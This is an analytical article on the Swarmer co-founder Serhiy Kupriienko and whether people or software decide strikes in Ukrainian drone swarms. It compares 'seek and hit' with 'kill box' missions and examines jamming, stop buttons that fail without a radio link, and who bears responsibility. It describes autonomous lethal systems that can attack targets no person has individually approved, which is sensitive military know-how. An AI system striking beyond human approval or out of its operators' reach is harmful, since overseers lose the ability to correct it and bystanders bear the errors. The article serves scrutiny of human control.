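# Serhiy Kupriienko on keeping humans in control of targeting decisions in drone swarms

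## Who is Serhiy Kupriienko, and what does his drone software do?

Serhiy Kupriienko is a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur and a co-founder of Swarmer, a company that writes software for groups of drones. The software lets the drones share information and divide up the work, while one person sets the task for the whole group. Ukrainian forces have used it in the war against Russia. Many of these drones carry explosives, so the software's design affects whether a person or the software chooses to hit a particular vehicle or soldier. Kupriienko says that people decide on strikes, though he has also described missions in which an officer approves an area and the drones then find and hit targets there without further approval.

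### Career and company

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Kupriienko worked for Amazon in Ukraine, where he led the AI department of Ring, a maker of smart doorbells, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. Zonebourse's *Serhii Kuprienko*, a page of investor data and a fairly weak source, dates his time at Ring to 2019–2021 and lists a Stanford MBA from 2022. The host of The Vertical Space's *#95 Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer*, a 2025 podcast episode, said he had studied the ethics of AI at the London School of Economics, but didn't say what the course covered. The spelling Serhii Kupriienko is common in English, but the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua uses Serhiy Kuprienko, and Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm* uses Sergey Kuprienko.

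He founded Swarmer with Alex Fink in May 2023. He told Euromaidan Press, in *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025), that he had first tested the technology in 2020, and $70,000 of personal money funded early development. Investors put in $2.9 million in 2023 and $15 million in September 2025.

Swarmer sells autonomy software for drones. It also intends to sell complete systems once it completes its purchase of the ground-robot maker Ratel Robotics, which was still pending when Swarmer (2026) described the deal in November. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 17 March 2026, and the listing raised around $15 million, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*.

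Kupriienko no longer runs the company. In April 2026 he was still its "Global CEO". On 24 July a reorganisation put him in charge of a new research division, Swarmer Labs, and two days later he resigned as Global CEO with immediate effect, according to dev.ua's *Swarmer co-founder Serhiy Kuprienko has stepped down as CEO*. *Swarmer scoops up UGV maker Ratel Robotics* (Smith and Lunden, 2026) reports that he now has no executive role but is due to stay on the board until 2029. He remains a major shareholder and in August exercised options on almost four million shares.

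So Kupriienko has a financial interest in how people see the autonomy of these drones. An army short of pilots will pay for drones that need little human attention, while a government worried about machines that kill wants to hear that people stay in charge. Expectations matter a great deal to Swarmer. Smith and Lunden report that its stock rose about 520% on the first day of trading, and that its revenue for the whole second quarter of 2026 was $216,413.

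It is hard to tell how much the software has been used in combat. Swarmer (2026), in its third-quarter results, says its software has "supported" more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. Yet in July 2024, three months into that count, Kupriienko told Reuters, in a story carried by TechCentral, that the technology was still under development and had only had experimental trials on the battlefield. In October 2025 dev.ua's *Co-founder of Ukrainian startup Swarmer* cited an unnamed Ukrainian officer who reported more than a hundred uses, for laying mines and for attacking troops, equipment and infrastructure. The larger figure is not a total of swarm attacks, and the two may well count different things. Swarmer's figure could include flights by a single drone running some of its code, while the officer may have meant only group operations.

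### What he means by a swarm

Swarmer's products are all software, and Kabachynskyi names them in *Ukrainian Drone Swarm Firm Swarmer Eyes Nasdaq IPO After $15M Funding Boost* as Styx AI, Minas and Trident. The company does not build the drones, and it buys several of the parts a strike depends on from other companies, including jam-resistant radios, navigation that works without satellite signals, and the guidance that steers a drone through the last stretch to its target. Swarmer itself writes the software that the drones use to coordinate, and adapts it to each type of drone, which takes from a few weeks to a few months.

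Kupriienko uses "swarm" much more narrowly than is common in this war, where people apply the word to any large wave of drones, including the Russian mass attacks on Ukrainian cities. He told Kryzhanivska that every member of a swarm has complete information about all the others and can make decisions independently, with no leader and no single point of failure. If the enemy shoots one drone down, the others divide up its work. A person sets the goal for the group but does not direct the individual drones. On the podcast, he compared a swarm to a set of garden robots whose owner asks them to put the backyard in order and lets them settle among themselves which mows and which waters.

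This rules out much of what people call swarming. Flying in formation doesn't count, though he complained that generals kept asking which formations his drones flew, until he gave in and had his engineers add some. Light shows with thousands of drones don't count either, because each drone follows a preprogrammed route. He also excludes one operator switching between many drones, which he calls micromanagement.

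The group has no lead aircraft for a person to steer while the rest follow, so any control people have over it must come through the goal, the limits they set around it, and any points at which the software waits for their decision. In Kupriienko's definition, the drones work towards goals that humans set, or that another drone might set at some point in the future.

### Why he wants swarms

Kupriienko first argues that every small drone needs at least one pilot and larger ones need several, so an army that wants to fly a million drones must find a million pilots. Learning to fly takes two to four weeks, and learning to prepare and repair the bigger models takes about as long again. The shortage also limits sales. He told the outlet DOU, in remarks that dev.ua relayed, that outside Ukraine a manufacturer will not sell more than 100 drones to a client because the client doesn't have the people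 to fly them.

Kupriienko thinks adding pilots would not solve the whole problem, because pilots coordinate badly. They can't see one another's aircraft, and they have to check a map and talk over the radio to work out who is doing what. He told Reuters that people struggle to run operations with more than five drones. On The Vertical Space, he said that in the company's data, no more than three pilots ever tried to work as a group.

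Kupriienko traces the idea to a conversation in May 2023, when he asked three or four professional pilots and two ground crew members to plan an imaginary attack together on a building with enemy soldiers inside. They had four different drones and could stop the clock whenever they wanted to talk. At first the pilots protested that they didn't work together. Half an hour later, they had found useful tactics that they never had time to arrange in a real attack. For instance, one drone could bring a charge that penetrates the structure, and another could follow with a second charge. Kupriienko said people would need ten minutes to agree on that, while computers would need about 15 milliseconds, however large the group.

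The comparison is a founder's illustration, and he cited no measurement for it. His claim that the figure stays the same at any scale is also hard to reconcile with his remark, later in the same conversation, that the communication network is one of the main difficulties as groups grow. The 15 milliseconds cover only the time the drones take to agree among themselves. A person still needs as long as before to look at a video image and decide whether the object in it is a legitimate target, so that person looks more like the bottleneck as the rest of the mission gets faster.

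Pilot safety comes next. Pilots work close to the front and are a priority target for Russian fire, and Kupriienko's motto for the company is roughly "send drones, keep humans". He says commanders immediately see the value of moving pilots back. Some pilots were less pleased and asked whether the army would put them in the trenches if it no longer needed them at the controls.

Jamming is the reason others give most readily. Electronic warfare, which means jamming or deceiving radio and satellite signals, can cut the link between operator and drone. In the Reuters story, Max Makarchuk of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, estimated that most units flying small camera-guided attack drones hit their targets 30–50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%. A drone that can follow a target with its own camera does not need the pilot for the final approach. Kupriienko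 sounded lukewarm about this on the podcast. He said units had found that $200 was better spent on a stronger radio link than on automatic guidance, and drones that trail a fibre-optic cable are immune to jamming anyway. Jamming still matters a lot for human control, because an operator who has lost the link cannot approve a strike or call one off.

### The steps of a strike

Kupriienko has described two simple missions. In what he calls "seek and hit", drones search an area and a person marks each target on video. In a "kill box", an officer authorises attacks in a bounded area in advance, and the drones find and strike targets there themselves. Both involve the same eight tasks.

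1. *Choosing the area.* Someone decides where the drones will operate and where they must not fly, for example over friendly air defences that shoot at everything in the air. Kupriienko's example of a kill box measures 500 by 500 metres and lies 35 kilometres away.
2. *Navigating.* The drones work out their routes and fly there, often without GPS. He considers navigation the most justified of the doubts that engineers raise about swarms.
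3. *Searching.* Drones with cameras look for possible targets. Errors carry over from the previous step: Swarmer's developers assumed in one project that navigation would miss the intended point by some 300 metres, and they had to write search strategies to make up for it.
4. *Identifying.* Someone or something has to tell a tank from a tractor, and an enemy from a friend or a civilian. Kupriienko told The Air Current that telling friend from foe is a "core problem" of any military engagement, with or without drones. On the podcast he was scathing about computer vision, which in his account grew up on internet pictures of cats and did not work on the battlefield.
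5. *Approving.* A person authorises the use of force, either against one particular target or against whatever of a given kind turns up in the area.
6. *Assigning a drone.* This is task allocation, the software's choice of which drone does which job. A drone with an anti-personnel charge takes the infantry and another takes the vehicle. The operator sees only how many shots the group has left.
7. *Attacking.* The drone flies into the target or drops its charge. In seek and hit this follows a target lock: a person marks an object on the video image, and the drone then follows and hits it. Kupriienko calls this a "pixel lock" and admits that the guidance behind it has disappointed, partly because pilots had to learn to approach targets at an angle that suited it.
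8. *Assessing the damage.* Someone checks whether the attack worked and whether to send another drone. Kupriienko says very little about this. His kill box drones are supposed to skip vehicles that are already wrecks, so they would need at least some means of recognising one.

The order of the steps can change, and the timing of approval matters most. In seek and hit, approval comes after identification, when a particular object is on the screen. In a kill box, it comes before the search begins, when nobody knows what the drones will find. A kill box therefore depends heavily on automatic identification, which, Kupriienko told dev.ua in October 2025, was not yet in use.

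### Terms for human control

Debates about such weapons rely on a few terms that people often confuse. A system with a human in the loop cannot strike until a person approves that strike. With a human on the loop, the system can strike by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted or the radio is jammed, the attack goes ahead only in the second case.

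An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. This includes systems with a human on the loop, which can attack without any action from the person watching. A drone that flies itself for 30 kilometres and then waits for a person to approve the target is not an autonomous weapon, because the definition covers selecting and attacking targets, not flying. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes what would be a clear case, a reported Ukrainian test in which drones had full authority to select and kill targets with no human oversight. The claim comes from the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine fields no systems that can select and engage targets without human involvement, but drones that fly without a constant live link to a person have become fairly common there.

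Meaningful human control is a proposed requirement that people keep enough understanding, judgment and power to intervene to be responsible for each use of force. States have discussed it at the United Nations, but how much is enough is in dispute. An operator who approves every strike is in the loop, but may still lack meaningful control if they have only two seconds and a blurred picture to go on.

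### "Ethical Skynet"

In an interview quoted by dev.ua, Kupriienko said he woke up one morning with the idea of making "a normal, ethical Skynet", a reference to the artificial intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He has three children and his family lives in Kyiv, and he said he wanted a system to protect them that he could trust not to break down one day. Elsewhere, he said it would never be like a scary film in which 20 million drones fly out and recognise faces.

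He used nearly the same phrase, "Skynet with ethical principles in place", when he described to The Air Current an operating system that would let robots work together. He didn't list the principles there, but he said that because people fear AI, Swarmer built its system so that an operator understands what is happening and what will happen next. These remarks describe a machine that is dependable and easy to follow. Both qualities are valuable in a weapon, and a kill box mission could have both, but neither determines who has to approve a strike.

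## Which decisions does he leave to people, and which to the software?

In one interview, Kupriienko said that people should always confirm an attack, but within minutes he described a kill box in which nobody would confirm attacks. The two statements may be consistent, depending on what he means by a decision to strike and which words are his. Reporters wrote some of the clearest assurances of human control.

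### What he has said since 2024

In July 2024, Reuters reported, in a story carried by TechCentral, that Swarmer's software could carry out decisions instantly across a group of drones, "with a human only stepping in to green-light automated strikes". Those are the reporter's words, and the story's quotes from Kupriienko are about how many drones people can manage. A Mind.ua reporter also wrote in 2024 that a human makes the final decision to strike, but Kupriienko was less specific. He said that "a person should be responsible for key decisions", and didn't say which decisions are key. An army could claim to follow that rule if an officer chose the area and the drones decided everything else.

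He was more precise in a podcast interview with Jim Rutt on 4 July 2024. Kupriienko said that Swarmer had kept humans in the loop for attacks from the first day. The software may send a different drone, try another approach, or call off an attack if it determines that the target is unreachable, but a person should always confirm the attack. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 247* is rough, and neither man has revised it, so its substance is more reliable than its wording.

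Rutt objected that waiting for a person would be a serious handicap when drones fight other drones. Kupriienko replied that Swarmer was still looking for the answer. He thought a well-built AI would decide faster than people and make fewer mistakes. He also thought it could explain its decisions, unlike soldiers who take mortar fire from a forest and want to flatten the whole forest in anger. He then brought up the kill box, which in a fight between drones would be a block of airspace. A person declares everything inside it an enemy and takes responsibility for any collateral damage.

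Speed is a good argument for leaving the person out in air combat, where a person may be too slow to matter and the targets are machines. But when Kupriienko described the kill box again on The Vertical Space in June 2025, the targets were ground vehicles, which usually have people in them. A few seconds' delay matters much less with those targets, and he didn't give speed as the reason for leaving the person out.

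His firmest public assurance came four months later, on 13 October 2025, when Euromaidan Press quoted him as saying that the operator is responsible for the decision to strike a target. The system can cancel a task or "change the target", he said, but "the final decision to strike remains with the person". He added that everything currently works as in a classical army, where command gives permission to eliminate "a specific target". These may not be his exact words. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Startup Swarmer Secures $15M in Record-Breaking Defense Tech Funding Round* credits the Ukrainian outlet Delo.ua with a report on Swarmer's funding that same day, and if Euromaidan Press took the quotations from that report, they are probably translations.

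Earlier that month, dev.ua's *Swarmer drone swarm*, a digest of his interviews, quoted him as saying that Swarmer keeps "a person in the decision-making chain". He said this person is a unit commander or another officer, who decides to kill and must choose in a balanced, professional way. The officer is responsible for there being no forces in a particular area, he said, and the risks are the same as with conventional weapons. This is much closer to the kill box, since an officer can vouch for an area without having seen any targets in it.

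By April 2026 he had described the kill box again, to the Ukrainian outlet NV Business, in remarks that Kryzhanivska quotes. A person assigns ten drones to find and strike tanks or electronic warfare systems in a designated area, and must make sure that no civilians are there.

### Seek and hit, step by step

Kupriienko gives his fullest account of both missions on The Vertical Space. In seek and hit, a person sets the area, picks the type of mission and assigns a group of 10 to 15 drones to it. Some of the drones do reconnaissance and the rest carry explosives.

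Once the drones arrive, the operator watches video from one of them, marks targets and identifies each one, for example as a vehicle or infantry. The software chooses which drone to use.

One of his two reasons for keeping a person in this loop is safety. These missions take place 10 to 15 kilometres away, where he thinks the human arrangements for telling friend from foe are more likely to fail. In a fitting example from The Air Current, a group of drones goes up to stop an incoming assault and the operator selects targets on a screen. With attackers and defenders that close together, an error could easily kill people on the operator's own side.

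The other reason is to give the operator "a sense of control". He said lack of control is one of the biggest fears among the soldiers who use the system, and that Swarmer tries to find such fears and manage them. In seek and hit, as he describes it, the operator has actual control as well as the feeling of it, because no drone attacks until a person has marked something. He also said that an operator can take over a drone and make the strike by hand, or leave it to the automated system if they are sure it works. He doesn't think a person could rescue a whole swarm by taking over manually.

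### The kill box, step by step

In Kupriienko's example of a kill box mission, an officer first vouches that a 25-hectare area some 35 kilometres away contains no civilians or friendly forces. The officer then tells the drones to find and hit all the vehicles there. Five drones with ten payloads leave, "completely autonomous", which Kupriienko compared to sending out a squad of special forces.

That comparison implies that the drones have a lot of judgment, since soldiers who find a school bus where they expected trucks will hold their fire and report it. Kupriienko has since been more modest about the software. According to Kryzhanivska's summary of the NV interview, the company deliberately limits how much the system decides, keeping it well below the level of a human pilot.

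The order also differs between the two accounts. In June 2025 the drones were to hit all the vehicles in the box, while in April 2026 they were to look for tanks or electronic warfare systems. The broader order is easier for software, which only has to recognise a vehicle, but then only the officer's assurance that no civilian vehicles are there protects a farmer's van or an ambulance. With the narrower order, the software could act as a second check if it can reliably tell a tank from other vehicles.

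It isn't entirely clear who gives the assurance. Kupriienko speaks of an officer, but in The Air Current's paraphrase the operator can define a kill box if they feel confident that the area is clear. An officer planning an operation would normally have access to reconnaissance and the positions of neighbouring units, while an operator may have neither. Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press that someone fresh out of school can master the system in half an hour, but he presumably meant the controls, not judging whether a village 35 kilometres away is empty.

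The table sets out who acts at each step, mostly following his June 2025 account.

| Step | Seek and hit | Kill box |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the area | A person, who also marks places to avoid | An officer, who vouches that no civilians or friendly forces are inside |
| Navigating | Software | Software |
| Searching | Software flies the drones; a person watches the video | Software |
| Identifying | A person, from the video | Software |
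| Approving | A person, one target at a time | The officer, for the whole box, before the drones leave |
| Assigning a drone | Software, according to payload | Software |
| Attacking | Software, after the target lock | Software |
| Assessing the damage | Drones can send back images; he doesn't say who judges them | Unclear, though the drones must recognise wrecks |

The two missions in the table differ at the searching, identifying and approving steps. Once the officer has approved the box, the remaining steps don't need a person.

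### Do the statements fit together?

Kupriienko described the kill box in July 2024 and June 2025, gave his assurance about the final decision in October 2025, and spoke of the kill box again in April 2026, so he didn't simply change his mind.

The two statements can be reconciled if the assurance describes current practice and the kill box is a plan, and there is a fair amount of evidence for this reading. Kupriienko described both missions when the hosts of The Vertical Space asked him about concepts that Swarmer was "working towards or trying to enable". Earlier in the episode he said soldiers most wanted a drone they could throw into the air with orders to find and strike whoever was out there, which he called a silver bullet that nobody had delivered yet. The automatic target recognition that a kill box needs was not yet in use in October 2025, and even in April 2026 he asked NV's readers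 to imagine the scenario.

Evidence from combat in 2025 also supports this. According to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, a reconnaissance drone mapped the route and the bomber drones settled the order of attack among themselves, while Swarmer said that humans approved the strikes. Kupriienko told Rutt in 2024 that armies were already using kill boxes on the battlefield, but he was probably referring to the general practice of clearing an area for fire, since kill boxes are much older than drone swarms.

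If this is right, the October assurance holds only while the technology remains limited. He was speaking about "right now", and in the same interview he said it was difficult to give a date for when AI would "fully do all the work", which suggests that he expects it to happen. He had told Rutt much the same, forecasting that a soldier would take a small drone out of a backpack, tell it that there was a tank 250 metres to the south, and release it.

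The other way to reconcile the statements is to read "the decision to strike" as approval of the mission. The officer in the dev.ua quotation decides to kill by vouching for an area. After explaining the kill box to Rutt, Kupriienko added that a human is always responsible for it, as though this satisfied the principle he had stated a few minutes before. Kryzhanivska also summarises an interview Kupriienko gave to the newsletter Eastern Circles, in which one operator supervises the mission while the drones handle navigation, targeting and adaptation. If "targeting" includes choosing targets, the operator decides only whether to send the drones.

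This doesn't fit the October 2025 statement, which mentions an operator and permission for a specific target, because a 25-hectare box is not a specific target. That statement describes seek and hit, and is most likely an accurate account of what operators were doing at the time.

Both explanations are probably partly true. In October Kupriienko was describing current practice, and he sees no conflict with the kill box because his concern is that a particular person answers for the result. He has been consistent about that since 2024, but not about whether a person looks at each target before a drone hits it, which is what most people would take "the final decision to strike" to mean.

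His co-founder has since given an account that doesn't include a kill box. In *NATO Drones*, a September article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, Fink and Westlake (2026) ask the reader to picture a Ukrainian command centre. Software works out which drone is best placed to continue, based on location, payload and chances of survival. The operator then assesses what the drones have found, confirms the target and makes the final decision on whether to engage. This matches seek and hit, though the article doesn't use that term. But the scene is imagined, Fink and Westlake are urging NATO to adopt this kind of technology, and Kupriienko had resigned as Global CEO two months earlier. The account is therefore decent evidence of how Swarmer wants people to see its software, but not enough to establish what Kupriienko meant.

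### When the system changes the target

The remark in the October statement that the system may "change the target" raises another difficulty. If an operator approves an attack on a tank and the drones hit a truck instead, nobody has approved the attack on the truck.

He may have meant something harmless, that drones can trade targets a person has already approved. A month earlier, Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* quoted him as saying that linked drones can "exchange the targets" or choose the appropriate payload. If an operator has marked a tank and a truck, and two drones trade assignments on the way, the trade needs no new approval because a person has still approved both targets.

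The word may also be a mistake for "drone". In 2024 he told Rutt, in a sentence with almost the same structure, that the system can cancel an attack on something unreachable, that it can change the *drone*, and that a human confirms. A slip in translation or editing could easily have turned one word into the other.

The software may be able to pick an object that no person has marked, which would be worrying. With a human in the loop, each new target needs a new approval. Kupriienko seems to agree, since the end of his sentence leaves the final decision with the person. In that case, the software would propose the new target and wait. But he has never described how this would work, such as how long the drones would wait or what they would do if nobody answered.

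Jamming can cut drones off from their operator. In April 2026, dev.ua's *There is no single 'king' in architecture* reported his explanation that drones which lose contact with the operator stay in touch with one another and continue the task. He had given Rutt an example in which a human orders an attack on a tank and jamming then cuts two drones off from each other as well. Each drone estimates its own chance of success from its payload, battery and distance to the tank, and the other's chance from the last data it received. If the first drone calculates 0.75 for itself and 0.95 for the second, it holds back, while the second does the same calculation and attacks.

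The human in that example chose the tank before the jamming began, and the software only chose which drone would hit it. This is task allocation, and the human's approval still stands. But if the tank has driven off and the drones find another vehicle nearby, they can't ask a person whether to attack it. A cautious design would make them give up the attack, while under the logic of the kill box they could go ahead. Kupriienko hasn't said which rule applies in seek and hit, and that rule determines whether a person really approves every target.

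Even task allocation can affect who gets hurt. In Kupriienko's account, the software matches the charge to the type of target, and he doesn't mention bystanders as a factor. A larger charge endangers more people around the target, so an operator who approved a strike with a small charge might have refused the same strike with a large one.

### Priorities, responsibility and the comparison with artillery

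Kupriienko responds to the worry that drones will decide for themselves by saying that they operate within "predefined priorities". He told Rutt that a trained model makes decisions, and that strict rules, including the kill box, limit which decisions it can make. Keeping the drones predictable for operators makes them somewhat less efficient, and he said the company would revisit that trade-off in a year or two.

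Kupriienko told NV that the person who assigns the task stays responsible, just as with artillery or the Grad, a truck-mounted launcher that fires salvos of unguided rockets. The comparison has some merit, since an artillery officer also doesn't see every person a barrage will hit and has to find out beforehand whether civilians are in the area. A Grad salvo also can't single out tanks, so drones that attacked only tanks would probably do far less damage to the same 25 hectares.

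But the officer in charge of a Grad knows more about what will happen than one who launches a drone. The rockets arrive within a couple of minutes and land roughly where the crew aimed them. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 20 minutes to cover 35 kilometres, and then it has to search. A family car can drive into the box in that time. Fink and Westlake warn that once drones are in contested airspace and communications begin to fail, there may be little chance to correct bad intelligence, and autonomy can speed up the consequences.

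Unlike a rocket, the drones also have to judge whether the shape in the camera image is a tank. The officer's priorities determine what kind of target they look for. So Kupriienko's claim that the drones don't independently decide what to do is true of the kind of target, but the software does decide which particular object counts as one.

That makes it harder to put all the responsibility on the officer. If the officer says the area is clear and it isn't, the comparison with artillery works well. But if the officer checks everything properly and the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, the fault lies in a judgment the officer neither made nor saw. Kupriienko told NV that Swarmer wants to be able to trace every error to its root cause. Some of those causes will be in the company's own code, and he hasn't said who should answer for them.

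## Can one person control a swarm once it is flying?

Kupriienko's answer is mostly no. He told The Vertical Space that when 25 drones carrying two kilograms each are overhead, nobody can intervene and "fix all the 25 drones". In an interview with Eastern Circles, summarised by Kryzhanivska, he said that a human operator can step in when something goes wrong with a single drone, but that this is impossible with a swarm.

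Kupriienko traces part of the problem to manufacturers still designing drones for a pilot, who can override the controls when something breaks. An operator can take over one drone in a swarm, which helps if its camera freezes but doesn't help much if all the drones have the same fault at once. Drones that run the same software under the same jamming will often fail together. They also share information, so one drone's mistake could mislead the rest. When NV asked Kupriienko whether one error could set off a chain of wrong decisions in a swarm, he agreed that mistakes were possible and said that, unlike ChatGPT's mistakes, these could kill people.

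### Planning for failure

Because nobody can rescue the swarm manually, its developers have to decide in advance how the drones will respond to lost communication, a missed destination, a malfunctioning payload or a change on the battlefield. Kupriienko says this takes a "huge set of fallback strategies", but he hasn't said what they are. A drone that can't determine its position could fly home, land or carry on, but none of these is fully safe when it is armed. Flying home may take the explosives over friendly troops, and landing leaves them on someone's land.

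For testing, Kupriienko borrows from the makers of self-driving cars, who he says have partly solved similar problems. He told NV that Swarmer wants to reduce the number of errors and trace each one to its cause so that it doesn't happen again in combat. This approach is sensible but harder to apply to drones. A self-driving car can usually pull over when something goes wrong, and no army is developing new ways to disrupt it. Its records also tend to survive an error, while an attack drone's stored data is destroyed when it explodes. Other drones may hold some of that data, unless the jamming that caused the error also stopped them from sharing it. Even when an error can be traced, doing so helps only on later missions.

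### The stop button

Kupriienko also offers a "big red button" to stop the swarm. He says people constantly ask him whether they can stop it, and he invites them to press the button and assures them that it will work. It presumably does in a demonstration, but in combat it works only if the drones receive its radio message.

Jamming floods the radio band with so much energy that a drone can't pick out the operator's signal. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes large Russian jammers that cover wide areas and portable ones that protect the 200–300 metres around valuable equipment. The portable ones are a particular problem for a stop button because they tend to cut the link in the last seconds of an attack, when an operator who has just noticed a mistake would most want to press it.

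Many drones can already finish an attack without a radio link to the pilot. CSIS describes VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system that takes over once the pilot has locked it onto a target. The drone then needs no further input, and the pilot can make small corrections only if the radio still works. This is very useful against jammers, but it also means the drone can carry out the attack when an order to stop can't reach it.

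A swarm that loses contact with its operator therefore has to follow the instructions it already has. The developers could program the drones to turn back if a regular signal from the operator stops. Jamming would then have the same effect as the stop button, giving Russian troops an easy way to turn back every attack. If the drones carry on instead, the button won't work once the jamming starts. As a compromise, the drones could finish attacks that a person has approved but start no new ones. If a stop order reaches only one drone, that drone might also be able to pass it on to any others it can still communicate with.

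Kupriienko says that cut-off drones stay in touch with each other and continue the task. This sounds most like carrying on, but it could also fit the compromise if "the task" covers only targets that a person has already marked.

### Feeling in control

Kupriienko wants operators to get a "sense of control" from seek and hit. Swarmer has good reason to care about this, since soldiers won't use a weapon that frightens them, but a person can feel in control without being able to change what happens.

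An operator can change the outcome only if they understand what the drones are about to do, have time to decide, and can get an order through. Someone watching clear video may feel fully in control even though the drones have stopped receiving commands. An officer who gives the drones a strict time limit and then loses contact will probably feel helpless, but the attack will still end when the time runs out.

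Speed makes this harder. Kupriienko says commanders are very keen to have several drones waiting over the same area, each available within ten seconds of the last. An operator who approved targets at that rate would have ten seconds to look at each one and would need about four minutes for 25 drones. The operator can go more slowly, but then the army loses some of the speed it wanted the swarm for.

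### An illustration: 35 kilometres and 300 metres

Kupriienko hasn't given a speed for his kill box mission, so this illustration assumes 80 km/h, a little slower than in the artillery comparison above. At that speed, the drones need about 26 minutes to reach the box, so the officer's judgment about civilians is at least that old when they arrive. A car travelling at 50 km/h can cover almost 22 kilometres in that time. The officer could press the stop button if a reconnaissance drone saw the car coming, someone was still watching the box and the radio worked.

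The drones may also end up in the wrong place. Swarmer's developers allowed for navigation errors of 300 metres, but the box in Kupriienko's example is 500 metres wide, so its centre is only 250 metres from the nearest edge. Drones that aim for the centre and miss by 300 metres straight towards that edge would be 50 metres outside the box.

Suppose the drones don't detect the error and search a 500-metre square centred on the wrong point. Only 40% of the ground they search would lie inside the area the officer approved, or about a third if the error were diagonal. Even if the officer was right to approve that area, the drones could attack a vehicle outside it.

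The software that Kupriienko says compensates for this error may work well for finding targets, but keeping the drones inside the box is a separate problem. Searching a wider area would help find targets but make it harder to keep the drones inside the box. Software that recognised landmarks could help with both. Kupriienko didn't say which methods Swarmer uses, and the figure comes from one project, so drones on a real kill box mission might navigate much better.

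### What Ukrainian units have done

The most detailed public account of Swarmer's software in combat involves much smaller groups. The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025), excerpted on the technology site Slashdot, describes three drones that flew to a Russian position at night and decided among themselves when to strike. A Ukrainian officer said he typically uses three drones and that others have used as many as eight. Kupriienko said the company had tested 25.

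In a common mission, one reconnaissance drone and two bombers attack a trench. The operator assigns the drones a zone to search for an enemy position and gives "the command to engage when it is spotted". The drones then decide which of them drops its bombs and when.

The wording doesn't make clear when the operator orders the attack. The operator may wait until the trench appears on video, as in seek and hit, or may give the order at the start, to take effect whenever the drones find a trench, which would be closer to a kill box. Two articles based on the Journal's report disagree. *Drone Swarms Go to War* says that the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video and can abort the mission. TechUkraine's *How Ukraine is Using Autonomous Drone Swarms in Combat* says Ukrainian troops have "moved beyond human-in-the-loop drone operations".

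The first reading is more likely because it fits Kupriienko's description of seek and hit and Swarmer's statement that humans approved the strikes. TechUkraine, by contrast, seems to treat the choice of the exact moment as the decision to strike. But *Drone Swarms Go to War* isn't fully reliable, since it credits an officer with a quotation that the Journal attributes to Kupriienko.

If its details are right, a single approval can allow many strikes. A bomber may carry up to 25 small bombs, and the drones keep attacking until they recognise that the target has been destroyed. If the soldiers in the trench tried to surrender after the first few bombs, the operator would have to call off the rest. But the operator can transmit only once a minute, a limit meant to make enemy interference harder, and a bomber could probably drop several more in that time.

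The operator works with a planner and a navigator. Khomenko, in *Ukraine Just Changed Warfare Forever With AI-Guided Attack Drone Swarms, WSJ Reports*, says that these three people replace nine on a three-drone mission, which still leaves one crew member per drone. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that another Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, uses a single operator for a whole raid by five bombers.

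Swarmer counts more than 100,000 combat missions, but its prospectus says they ran at "varying degrees of autonomy" set by the users, so the total doesn't show how often a person approved the strike. There is also reason to doubt that many of the early missions involved swarms. CSIS found only small-scale experiments with swarming in Ukraine as of about the end of 2024. When The Vertical Space asked Kupriienko in June 2025 whether anyone was swarming in his sense of the word, he said he hadn't seen anything, though he may have meant anyone other than Swarmer.

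CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and found that people still made the decisions to attack, in large part for practical reasons. Sensors failed in bad weather, and software lost track of fast or camouflaged targets. The models were hard to understand, which made their behaviour in combat unpredictable, and Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. Officials also wanted people to keep making the critical ethical judgments, but better technology would remove several of the other reasons for human control. The army's long-term aim was to automate everything except the decision to attack. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* also reports that drones with machine learning still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

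In November, *Multi-drone control* (2026), a more recent account from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, described a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly there without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes of the flight.

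These drones carry cargo, and the ministry doesn't mention Swarmer. Kupriienko wouldn't call this a swarm, because he excludes systems in which one operator switches between drones. Still, if the same arrangement were used for strikes, it would put a person in charge when it matters most. But it would need a working link near the target, where jamming may be worst, and the operator could fly only one drone at a time.

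### Supervising a hundred robots

Research on large swarms is more encouraging about how many machines one person can direct. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes. They studied the last field exercise of OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A commander in a virtual reality headset sent drones and ground robots through a mock town to gather information and find a high-value target. On the main days of the study, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

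The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and the software could pick the vehicles and plan their routes. Adams told Oregon State University that one person can't drive that many vehicles, and compared the commander to a quarterback who calls a play and makes small adjustments.

The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, using measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. They counted 60 or more on a 100-point scale as overload. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates reached that level. But the share rose to 16% for the first 35 minutes when visitors came to watch and the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the commander struggled with a faulty communications network.

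That same day, the exercise showed why a stop button needs a working link. In strong winds, some of the older drones began falling almost immediately after launch. Colleagues urged the commander to recall the rest, but even with no enemy jamming, the commander couldn't issue the order until the control system started receiving data from the vehicles again several minutes later. Barca (2026), in *A review of human swarm interaction*, identifies delayed communication as a major problem for military swarms because it leaves operators unsure what the robots are doing, and calls for more research on working with poor links.

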